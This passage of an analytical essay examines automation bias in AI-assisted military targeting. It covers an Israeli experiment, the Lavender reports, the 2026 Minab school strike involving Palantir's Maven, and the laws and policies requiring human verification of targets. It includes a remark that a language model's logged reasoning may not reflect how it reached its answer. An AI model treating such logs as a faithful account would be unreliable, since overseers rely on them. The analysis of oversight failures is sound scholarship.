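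His essay and the abstract give the direction of these effects but not their size, since neither reports approval rates. Suppose half of the 2,015 took part in each experiment, half of those saw each source, and everyone judged one strike. A difference of about seven percentage points, such as 54 per cent approval against 47, would then be statistically significant. A gap of that size would hardly stop a mass approval of targets, but a gap of 30 points might.

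The comparison with human analysts also makes "aversion" hard to interpret, because soldiers can prefer analysts and still trust AI too much. Suppose soldiers approve 90 per cent of the strikes proposed by analysts and 80 per cent of those proposed by AI, but only 60 per cent of each deserve approval. They are still approving too many of the AI's recommendations. If analysts are more accurate, however, preferring them is good calibration. To show that soldiers rejected AI advice they should have followed, the researchers would need to compare approvals with the quality of the advice, as well as with approvals of human advice.

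Approval was also higher among men, politically conservative participants and those who felt more vengeful towards the adversary, according to a reader's summary of the results on Schneier on Security. If so, the same officers might have approved more strikes in the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, whether the recommendation came from an analyst or a machine.

An earlier pair of experiments, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had the opposite result on reliance. Participants identified enemies and civilian allies in a simulation, and a robot then gave them random feedback. Their accuracy fell by about 20 per cent because they changed correct answers too readily. But they were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian". This is the one similarity to the Israeli study, whose participants were most wary of the machine when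 many civilians might die.

### Why officers in a war might behave differently

Another reader on Schneier on Security wondered whether the Israeli participants acted differently because they knew researchers were watching. People usually take more care when someone is studying them, but that would lower approvals of strikes from both sources, so it does not obviously explain the gap between the two. Being watched could explain the gap if participants had heard of the Lavender controversy and wanted to show that they did not trust a machine blindly.

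The pressure to produce targets is harder to recreate. Roth writes that the intense demand for targets took precedence over the reviews that were normal before the war. An officer who turns down a name may have to justify it to a superior and find another, whereas a survey participant who turns down a strike has finished the task. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* also cites former personnel who told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that reservists with no intelligence background worked in the military's Targeting Directorate, searching for minor targets. Staff like these may lack the knowledge to dispute a recommendation even if they have the time.

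Repetition probably matters too. Common Dreams reports that one of Abraham's sources, B., recalled that "at first, we did checks", which suggests that the checks later lapsed. This fits the laboratory finding that people monitor a steady system less closely after about 20 minutes. An officer who approves dozens of names a day and finds nothing wrong will soon expect to find nothing. An experiment participant who judges a few scenarios has no time to form this habit. The officer may also never learn which approvals were mistakes, because the aftermath of a strike does not reliably show whether the man killed was a militant.

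The source of a recommendation was also conspicuous in the experiment, because the researchers were testing its effect, but it may not have been visible in the real organisation. NZ Herald reports that intelligence reached senior leaders with no indication of how it had been derived. A commander who distrusts software cannot act on that distrust without knowing which names the software supplied. Labelling the source would take almost no effort, and the experiment suggests that it would change some decisions.

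Commanders may simply have decided how many errors and civilian deaths to accept. Two of Abraham's sources alleged that early rules allowed attacks expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians alongside a junior operative. Common Dreams' *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026) relays a New York Times investigation which found that officers could risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike and up to 500 a day, a daily limit that the military lifted after a few days. A reviewer under such rules may approve a doubtful name quickly without believing that the machine is right, because his superiors have told him that the doubt is acceptable.

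In The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025), Mr Daniels, a former British officer with Israeli military contacts, said that a low-value target might need a 95 per cent probability of correct identification, but that 60 per cent might be enough for a high-value one. If striking the wrong person is equally bad in both cases, these thresholds imply that commanders value killing a senior target almost 13 times as much as killing a junior one. Two in five strikes made at 60 per cent would hit the wrong person, even if the reviewer applied the threshold perfectly.

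His account is hard to reconcile with the reports about Lavender. According to Fortune, most people on the list were of low importance, which was a reason for giving them only seconds of review. If the list was wrong in 10 per cent of cases, it would on average have fallen short of a 95 per cent standard for such people. Either units used different standards, or officers did not apply the stricter one to every name.

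The strike on the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023 shows that a reviewer's scepticism could change little once a commander had accepted the risk. Veterans told Haaretz they knew that a Hamas commander, Ibrahim Biari, was underground, but not which building he was under. They could get no better intelligence, so the military chose to bring down several occupied buildings. The decision went up to the chief of staff, and planners calculated that the strike would kill or wound about 100 people. One of the veterans later said about 250 had died. Everyone involved knew the intelligence was incomplete, so over-reliance on a machine explains little about this strike.

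The policy was still connected to the software. All Israel News' *IDF soldiers say AI system known as 'the Gospel'* relays a Washington Post report in which people familiar with the military's practices said the military had greatly increased the number of civilian deaths it would accept. Some of them argued that automation had enabled this by making it easy to find large numbers of low-level targets. A rule allowing 20 civilian deaths per junior fighter permits far more deaths when the army has thousands of junior fighters on a list.

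The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that Israeli soldiers are naturally inclined to follow software's recommendations. It is much weaker evidence against the reports of quick approval, because an officer can distrust a system and still approve its targets if his orders, workload and colleagues all encourage it. Even if all of Abraham's sources told the truth, automation bias in individual officers may be a poor description of what happened. The organisation as a whole could still have relied on Lavender more than its accuracy and the stakes warranted.

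### More trust or better judgment

Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky found that explanations narrowed the gap between AI and human sources and, according to the abstract, promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations. Higher approval of AI recommendations could mean that soldiers' trust was better calibrated or that they had become easier to persuade. The invented figures below describe 1,000 proposed strikes, of which 800 are sound and 200 are based on a wrong identification.

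| | Sound strikes approved | Wrong strikes approved | All approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| With an explanation that only raises trust | 600 | 150 | 750 |
| With an explanation that improves judgment | 700 | 50 | 750 |

Overall approval rises from 60 to 75 per cent in both the second and third rows. The explanation leads to 30 more wrong strikes in the second row and prevents 70 in the third. Judged by overall approval, aversion to the algorithm would appear to fall by the same amount in both.

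The gap could close without any rise in trust in AI. According to the reader's summary on Schneier on Security, the second experiment gave participants three pieces of source data about the target. If the analysts' recommendations came with the same data, some soldiers may have noticed how thin the evidence was and approved fewer of the analysts' strikes, which would also be an improvement.

Whether an explanation helps a reviewer depends largely on what it contains. In a September 2024 analysis discussed in *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day*, Human Rights Watch warned about methods that link people to armed groups through shared chat groups or repeated changes of phone and address. Displaced families do these things too. Three such items on a screen can look like separate reasons for suspicion even when they all come from one phone that a man borrowed from his cousin. A careful reviewer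 might notice this and reject the target, but a hurried one might find the list convincing.

An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. Another reader on Schneier on Security pointed out that an analyst who sees some of a system's inputs cannot tell whether the system left others out. A reviewer needs to see the evidence against an identification, such as a record that the man works for the civil defence service, as well as the evidence for it.

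Researchers could test whether explanations improve judgment by including some recommendations with a flaw that the source data reveals, such as a phone that changed hands the week before. If explanations help, soldiers who see the data should approve fewer of the flawed strikes and more of the sound ones. Repeating the test after several hundred routine approvals, with a superior asking for more targets, would show how much of the improvement remains.

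## The Maven Smart System and the Minab school strike of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and US targeting records still listed the site as military. Officials who worked on an unpublished Pentagon inquiry said some American staff had expected their software, the Maven Smart System, to warn them about outdated intelligence. There is no public evidence that anyone had given it that task. This differs from the reported problem in Gaza, where officers spent too little time reviewing suggestions from their software.

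### What Maven combines and recommends

Palantir, an American data-analytics company, makes Maven. Bloomberg reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) that the program combines more than 150 data inputs. Military Times lists satellite images, drone feeds, radar data and intercepted signals among them. While Centcom, the US military command for the Middle East, was planning the attack on Iran, Maven suggested targets with their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that Maven also helps staff choose munitions and calculate how much fuel an attack needs.

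At the time of the strike, Maven used Anthropic's language model Claude to summarise documents. Military Times reports that Claude also helped rank targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. By March the Trump administration was replacing Claude with rival models after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on its use.

Each of these outputs depends on the record of what is at a location. If the record is wrong, Maven could give a building's exact coordinates, rank it sensibly as an IRGC naval facility and recommend a suitable missile even though the building is a school.

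Before the war, part of the case for Maven was that it needed very few people. CSET reported in 2024 that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could direct artillery as efficiently as an earlier targeting cell of about 2,000. That comparison does not measure how many of the targets are correct. With 1,000 targets to process in an eight-hour shift, 2,000 people have 16 hours of staff time for each target, and 20 people have less than ten minutes. Much of the larger cell's time presumably went on moving data that software now moves automatically. But people who handle a file sometimes notice mistakes in it, and a headquarters without them needs another way to catch those mistakes.

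Military Times also repeats Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are too old to show what Maven could recognise in 2026. They also have little to do with Minab, where the building was clearly visible but wrongly labelled.

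In a 2021 Air Force test, an experimental targeting program was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90 per cent. Staff could not have used that score to judge how much to trust the program.

### A school in plain view

Satellite images show how the site changed. In 2013 the school and the base formed a single compound, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The Washington Post's analysis found that a wall was built between them in 2015 and that separate entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016. By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Images from December 2025 showed dozens of people apparently playing in the yard, according to a CNN report relayed in Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*. The school also had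 a website with dozens of photographs of its pupils, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years-long online presence* (2026).

On the day of the strike, the school was phoning parents to collect their children. The provincial governor said the attack happened at about 10.45 am, roughly an hour after the bombing of Iran began. A father told the Post that he arrived at about 11.20 and was waiting at the front door when he heard the first explosion. Bloomberg reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds. Eight munitions experts told the Post that a video appeared to show a Tomahawk hitting a building near the school. The US Navy fires Tomahawks, and neither Israel nor Iran has them.

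The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and in July President Trump said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. But the weapon, the simultaneous US attack on the base next door and the reported findings of the military's own preliminary inquiry leave little doubt that the United States was responsible. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military almost immediately had evidence of a strike on the school site.

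Death tolls vary. Human Rights Watch (2026) repeated an early figure that Iranian authorities gave to the New York Times, and CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* gives the count from Iranian state media. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) gives the detailed count that Minab's prosecutor published in April. The two UN figures come from EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

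| Who gave the figure | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, March | At least 175 | "Scores" |
| Iranian state media | At least 182 | At least 168 |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| UN communication, July | At least 168 | Not given |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | 157 | 123 |

The prosecutor's total also includes 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. His count, Amnesty's and the UN mission's are almost the same and are probably the most reliable. The number 168 appears in one place as the total and in another as the number of children, so somebody may have confused the two. Some cases may never be certain. Airwars, which records civilian casualties, lists one young boy as missing because his family found only a shoe.

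### Why the record stayed wrong

The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. Each entry has an agency responsible for updating it. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the agency responsible for this entry was probably either the DIA or Centcom's own intelligence staff.

In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and wrote a remark in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official targeting database, and the remark never reached commanders (Bloomberg, in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, June 2026). Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but no one corrected the entry.

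The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using images that nobody had updated in seven years. Images from about 2019 would already have shown the wall, the entrances and the playground, so their age alone does not explain the mistake. Either nobody looked at them closely, or people who expected a naval facility did not recognise a school.

The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people to enter changes by hand. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Pentagon doctrine revised in April 2026 still treats MIDB as the authoritative source, although in 2020 Congress's auditors reported "long-standing deficiencies" in it. *Clarification* (Madhani, Frankel and colleagues, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites were also out of date, and that a Pentagon office was discussing how to update them.

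Updating such records properly takes a long time. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, US intelligence staff began refreshing several thousand old targets there with new images and other sources. They needed more than a year to update the critical information. Before the attack on Iran, staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets within days, according to The New Indian Express.

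### Warnings that commanders bypassed

CNN reported in July that the databases did contain warnings. Three people familiar with the decisions said that many Iranian entries in MIDB and MARS were marked as years out of date. The information "needed to be re-vetted", as quoted in Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*. A senior officer had to approve such an entry before it could join the target list. The sources said that senior commanders approved the entries anyway. Two of the three said that the commanders did so for speed and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. Centcom declined to comment, citing the inquiry.

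Much of the intelligence was more than ten years old, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), which summarizes CNN's report. Analysts first updated the entries for mobile targets and for sites that most threatened US forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. They had not finished updating the entries for fixed sites when the war began.

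This order made sense for the safety of American forces, because a launcher may have moved since the last report. It was worse for civilians, because an old entry for a building may still have the right coordinates even though the building's use has changed. Fixed targets were also the easiest to postpone, since a building will still be there a week later. Centcom could have attacked the launchers on the first day and held back fixed sites with old entries until someone had checked them. That would have given the IRGC time to move people and equipment out of real bases, but this is a much smaller drawback than delaying the whole attack.

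### The inquiry as officials describe it

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Centcom, ordered the inquiry and appointed an Air Force general from outside his command to lead it. Officials who worked on it spoke to Bloomberg anonymously for the September article and said there were limits on what they could share. In their account, many small failures led to the strike. The administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This left less time to finalise targets, and some staff at the headquarters relied too much on Maven.

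In earlier wars, staff took hours to list proposed targets and assess how well they fitted the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven did much of this work in several minutes. This need not have shortened the checks, because confirming what is in a building is a separate task. Staff could have spent the saved hours checking the older entries, but according to the officials, the pressure to strike quickly used up that time.

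No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. The Pentagon had built up teams for this work after a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of them, cutting the staff by about 90 per cent to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team fell from ten to one. According to SAN, Centcom later refilled a few of the posts to help with the Iran campaign.

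At ten minutes per target, ten specialists could have reviewed 1,000 targets in about two working days, while one specialist would have needed about 21. The cuts therefore made even a quick review of every target practically impossible for this team, but the officials also said commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews had been routine in recent years, though never mandatory. The specialists map where civilians are and suggest less dangerous ways to strike, so a review might well have drawn attention to a playground. Bloomberg's sources could not say whether a review would have been enough.

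Several other groups normally review a target, including intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military label stayed high as the site passed through these reviews. If five reviewers each caught half of all such errors independently, only about 3 per cent would get past all of them. But if all five started from the same database entry and none looked at a new image, the later reviewers would catch almost nothing that the first missed.

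Officials could also vet a target, an optional process in which they assess the intelligence behind it and look at new images. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the first day of a war. It is unclear whether Centcom vetted the target in this case, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

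### Did Maven recommend the school?

Bloomberg's sources said that the Minab site went into Maven with other potential targets, still labelled as an IRGC facility, and was later among the targets recommended for the first day. EconoTimes takes this to mean that Maven recommended it. That is the natural reading, though Bloomberg's wording could also mean that staff recommended the site with Maven's help.

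On both readings, Maven did not discover the target, because people had put the site in the database years earlier. A former senior defence official told the Post in March that he would be surprised if the site was not already on a target list, and he cautioned against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved. His remark is evidence against AI having found the school, but it does not rule out that Maven raised its priority.

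Early reports also disagreed about the target's label. One person told the Post that the approved target was a factory. Another said there was an arms depot in the same area, and did not know whether the United States had confused the two buildings or missed its target. Later accounts describe an IRGC naval facility. Without the inquiry's report, outsiders cannot see the entry, the ranking or the reasons Maven displayed.

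Albergotti reported in March that humans, not AI, were to blame. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told him that analysts had overlooked changes in satellite images or had failed to record public information about the school. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search or a closer look at the images could have prevented it. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and had no inside knowledge of the attack, told Military Times that the strike almost certainly hit coordinates somebody had supplied, and that AI was not the main problem.

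Albergotti's sources were probably right about the origin of the error, and later reporting supports them. But several of them were explaining how the military usually selects targets, whereas Bloomberg's September sources had worked on the inquiry into this strike. The two accounts are also compatible, since some people let the record go out of date and others relied on software to detect the error. Automation bias can keep a headquarters from catching an error that a human made.

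Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This is consistent with the officials' account, which did not describe a malfunction. Maven could work as designed and still give no warning if nobody had asked it to look for old data.

A person very likely made the final decision to strike at Minab, and nobody has suggested that Maven ordered the attack. Cooper said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and the retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had done so at Minab. But human approval does not show whether that person had any good way of knowing that the target was a school.

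### A check that nobody had assigned to the software

Bloomberg's sources could not explain why some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. One possible reason is that a program that combines 150 sources appears to have compared them with one another. In Lee and See's terms, this trust lacks specificity, because staff who had good reason to trust Maven to gather information also trusted it to verify that information. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government remains mainly responsible for data quality, but that users of such tools quite often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

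The result is an error of omission, and it is hard to notice because a screen with no warning looks the same whether the software checked and found nothing or never checked. Suppose 20 of 1,000 entries describe places that are no longer military. If Maven checked every entry and flagged 16 of the 20, about 4 in 1,000 of the targets without a warning would be wrong. If it did not check, 20 in 1,000 would be wrong. An officer who wrongly believes Maven checks the entries would underestimate the error rate by a factor of about five.

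That belief would still not have justified skipping a human check. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 staff-hours. If the checks caught half of the remaining errors, they would find ten at the true error rate, or one for every 17 hours of work, and two at the rate the officer believed in, or one for every 83 hours. Preventing an attack on a school is worth even 83 hours, about two weeks' work for one person. Misplaced trust in Maven may explain why some staff felt comfortable, but it does not explain why Centcom gave so little time to old entries.

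CNN's reporting suggests a more complicated mechanism. If its sources are right, the databases had already done part of the check by warning that the entry was old, and senior officers were responsible for acting on that warning. On this account, the officers knew the intelligence was old and accepted the risk without having the entry rechecked, rather than wrongly assuming that software had verified the target.

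The two accounts could describe different people. A commander might have waived a warning in the database, after which the site appeared in Maven as an approved target. Staff who saw it there without a warning might have been reassured. This sequence is a guess, because the published reports don't establish whether Maven displayed database warnings. Someone who knows which entries were stale could test it by examining the Maven display from February.

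Both accounts also rely on unnamed sources, some of whom may want to protect themselves or their agencies. Intelligence officials have a reason to stress that commanders ignored warnings, and commanders have a reason to blame the database and the software. The 2019 remark and the bypassed warnings should have left digital records, so publishing the inquiry could resolve much of the uncertainty.

### Palantir's tool for a second look

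After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence for facts that would disqualify a target and for inconsistencies that people may have missed. Some staff had thought Maven was doing this all along. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies.

A tool like this could save a great deal of work. In the example with 20 wrong entries, suppose it finds 16 of them and also flags 49 (5 per cent) of the 980 sound ones. Staff then have 65 entries to investigate instead of 1,000. If a thorough investigation takes five hours, the total falls from 5,000 staff-hours to 325, which a team of 20 could manage in about two days, although four wrong entries would still get through.

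The phrase "some anomalies" does not show how close the real tool comes to these figures. A commander would need to know how many wrong entries it misses, and analysts could find out by testing it on old records of places known to have since become schools or clinics. If staff treat a clean result as proof, they may stop making the checks that would have caught the other four.

The tool's access to data matters as much as its ability. It could not have found the 2019 remark unless somebody had connected it to the system where the analyst wrote it. Bloomberg's June report mentions an easier source, an automated comparison with public sites such as Google Maps, and says that the Pentagon had just introduced an AI project along these lines. Planners could search a stored copy of the map to avoid sending a secret target list to a public website. The comparison would probably have worked at Minab,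 since the school had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings. It would help less with a village school that isn't online.

More warnings will not help if commanders can set them aside as easily as CNN's sources say they did in February. A rule that postpones strikes on any flagged fixed target until a named person has examined a recent image would be a small burden on most days. On the first day of a war, a commander would have to choose openly between a shorter target list and a less certain one.

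### War-crime findings and a withheld report

The Los Angeles Times reported that a UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded in September 2026 that the United States had not taken every feasible step to confirm that the target was a military site. The mission said this failure "went beyond negligence" and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. EconoTimes describes the crime as directing an attack at a civilian object. Hindustan Times quotes a finding of indiscriminate attacks in an article that covers both Minab and a US strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd the same day. The mission's report is not binding, and the Pentagon declined to comment on it.

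The inquiry's leader submitted a version of his report in April, and Centcom has held it since. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the US military had also not ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant images and intelligence. A US official told CNN that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage, partly because agencies with a role in the strike should not investigate it. CNN's sources said in response that both could have happened at the same time.

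The official's reason for secrecy is respectable, but staff who do not know which check failed cannot adjust how far they trust the database, Maven or one another. According to Cohen's sources, only a handful of officers could see what the inquiry had learned in its interviews, while other commanders were still launching strikes against Iran. In March, Orenstein (2026) argued in *When Intelligence Fails* that the laws of war require taking the strike seriously to prevent the next failure.

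In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report on the strike until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would seek to force the report's release. Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to name a publication date by 26 October, and as of 23 October the Pentagon had not announced one.

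## Rules on who must check a recommendation

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to verify their targets. The UN fact-finding mission applied this duty, which predates military AI by decades, when it concluded that the United States had not taken every feasible step to confirm its target at Minab. Armed forces have added their own rules on human judgment, training and responsibility, but these rarely specify how long an officer must look at a recommendation or what to compare it with.

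### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so it covers both the staff officer who prepares a target and the commander who approves it. Both must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. In a review article for the International Committee of the Red Cross, Queguiner treats Article 57 as the main source for the precautions an attacker must take, and notes that all of them are limited to what is feasible.

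"Feasible" means practicable or possible at the time and in the circumstances, as the legal scholar Natali Gbele explains in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026). It depends on the information, time and technical means available, so no fixed list of checks applies to every strike. A commander who attacks from a distance may rely on intelligence that others collected but must still assess its reliability. Gbele also cites a report for the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. According to that report, commanders should set up an effective system for evaluating intelligence and make sure their forces use the available technical means to identify targets.

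The United States has never ratified the protocol, and Israel never joined it. Both still have a duty to verify targets because, as Gbele notes, the duty is also part of customary international law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined.

A slightly different standard applies to fighting at sea or in the air that is not directed at targets on land. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to the law on cyber operations, notes that Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable" rather than "all feasible" precautions in such fighting, and that a US Navy handbook also uses "all reasonable". A ship that fires at an aircraft over the sea, as the *Vincennes* did, would come under this standard. A quick look at an altitude readout seems both reasonable and feasible.

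### Whether faster tools change what is feasible

A tool that speeds up targeting can support two opposite arguments about whether verification is feasible. One is that if both sides act faster, opportunities close sooner and there is less time to verify. The other is that if software does hours of staff work in minutes, the staff has more time to verify. Gbele goes further, arguing that such tools widen the duty to verify because commanders must then assess the reliability of the system as well as the target. She adds that journalists had identified the Minab building as a school from public sources, so the check was apparently feasible.

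It matters who creates the time pressure. A crew facing an incoming missile has a minute because the enemy fired it, whereas an attacker who chooses the first day of a war and the number of targets sets its own deadline. If a self-imposed deadline could make verification unfeasible, commanders could escape the duty to verify by ordering more strikes. The second argument is therefore stronger for planned attacks. A commander may still have a sound reason to hit many targets at once, such as catching enemy forces before they disperse, and Article 57 does not specify how much surprise the commander must give up for a better check.

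Some lawyers argue that Article 57 doesn't require a human to verify targets. On this view, a sufficiently reliable program could check a target, but somebody would need good evidence that it worked. People would then verify the program instead of individual targets, much as Gbele suggests, although she would not let an insufficiently validated system replace other checks.

The duty to take feasible precautions can also cover the choice of a system's settings. Bo (2026), in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, explains that planners can choose which datasets a targeting platform uses and that such platforms can flag old data and prompt further checks. She argues that failing to configure these functions properly would itself breach that duty. Bo wrote in March, before Bloomberg reported that, after the strike, Palantir had added a function to recheck intelligence.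 If Maven had no suitable function in February, the failure would instead lie in relying on Maven without another check on the age of the data.

### Directive 3000.09 and the gap for advice

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but excludes systems "that are not weapon systems".

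In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this leaves out software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. The directive covers the classifier inside a Patriot battery because it is part of a weapon, but headquarters software could make the same kind of classification and pass it to a missile crew without being covered. They think policymakers have neglected such software because policymakers assume that a human who gives the final order has exercised judgment, even though the system has already shaped the options.

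The gap in the directive is not a gap in the law, since Article 57 applies to every attack. But the law leaves the practical arrangements to each army. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to require four things:

- one named person who is accountable for each engagement in which AI recommended the target or the use of lethal force
- careful human review of each AI-generated target at every stage of targeting
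- readable logs of the system's reasoning and output
- a legal review of the software itself

The second requirement would take a lot of staff time. Five ten-minute reviews of each of 1,000 targets would take about 833 staff-hours. Most of that time would be wasted if all five reviewers relied on the same old database entry, so requiring independent evidence would do more good than requiring a set number of reviews. The logs would help investigators, but a language model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

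### New Pentagon policy in 2026

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. It also called for faster adoption of AI, training for its users and standard methods for testing it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum places accountability for the use of AI with the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

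A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or made it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) wrote *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The 90 days ended on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text.

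Congress may put part of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence bill that would require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". A defence secretary would then find it harder to drop the phrase, but an officer reviewing a target on screen would still have no clearer idea of what it means.

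The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine applies more directly to that officer. The military approved the unpublished document in April. Bloomberg reviewed it, and its report appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and holds commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. It also envisions future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them.

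Another passage in the doctrine suggests that AI may corroborate data by comparing it across several platforms. This is a sensible use, but some Centcom staff had reportedly assumed that Maven was already doing this. The doctrine came after the Minab strike, so it did not cause that assumption, but it could encourage the same one in other units that don't know exactly which comparisons their software makes.

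Compliance with existing guidance is uneven. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises an October report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The office surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's 2021 responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. But the Pentagon office that helps teach the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February, which makes improvement less likely.

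The Pentagon has been much more specific about AI-written computer code. Under an instruction that took effect on 8 September, developers must treat such code as unverified input, and a human must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record which models and versions they used. An officer tracking a missile launcher can't wait a day for a review, as programmers usually can, but a similar rule would be practical when the target is a fixed building.

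### International texts and a British rulebook

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, says that states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limits, partly to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". It covers military AI in general, including decision support, but is not legally binding. It relies on training, although the evidence from West Point does not establish that training was why the cadets used advice better.

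The UN's 2025 draft text on autonomous weapons also addressed automation bias. According to a Washington Post report relayed in UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, the US and Russian delegations in later negotiations secured the removal of requirements that a human verify an AI-selected target before a strike and that the weapons operate predictably and reliably. The verification requirement was unusually concrete for an international text, but it applied only to autonomous weapons and did not define an adequate check.

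Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI from November 2024, covers AI across defence, while Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons. A British headquarters therefore cannot treat a planning tool as outside the policy just because it is not a weapon. JSP 936 also requires defence organisations to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, but that officer oversees the organisation's use of AI and does not check each recommendation.

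An article on command responsibility in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the policy wording of Australia's partners. It ends with five draft procedures for units, because formal doctrine had not yet supplied them. Unit procedures can name the officer who looks at the new image, which a national policy cannot easily do.

### What a rule can demand of the checker

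CSET recommends that commanders decide when, where and in what context their forces may use a decision-support system, and prepare those forces to change its settings as the risk changes. A unit might allow a vehicle classifier in open desert but require a second sensor in a town. CSET also wants operators involved in lethal operations to pass exams, units to renew their certification regularly, and a responsible-AI officer in each unit to record errors and harm.

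In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, proposes that one person find a target and another authorise the attack. The system would hide its confidence score until the analyst had recorded a judgment, and the person authorising the strike would have to give a one-sentence reason for it. He also wants software to make questioning a target as easy as approving it, since people will tend to approve if approving takes one click and questioning takes five.

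| Rule or proposal | Minimum time for a check | Named checker | Record | Test of the checkers |
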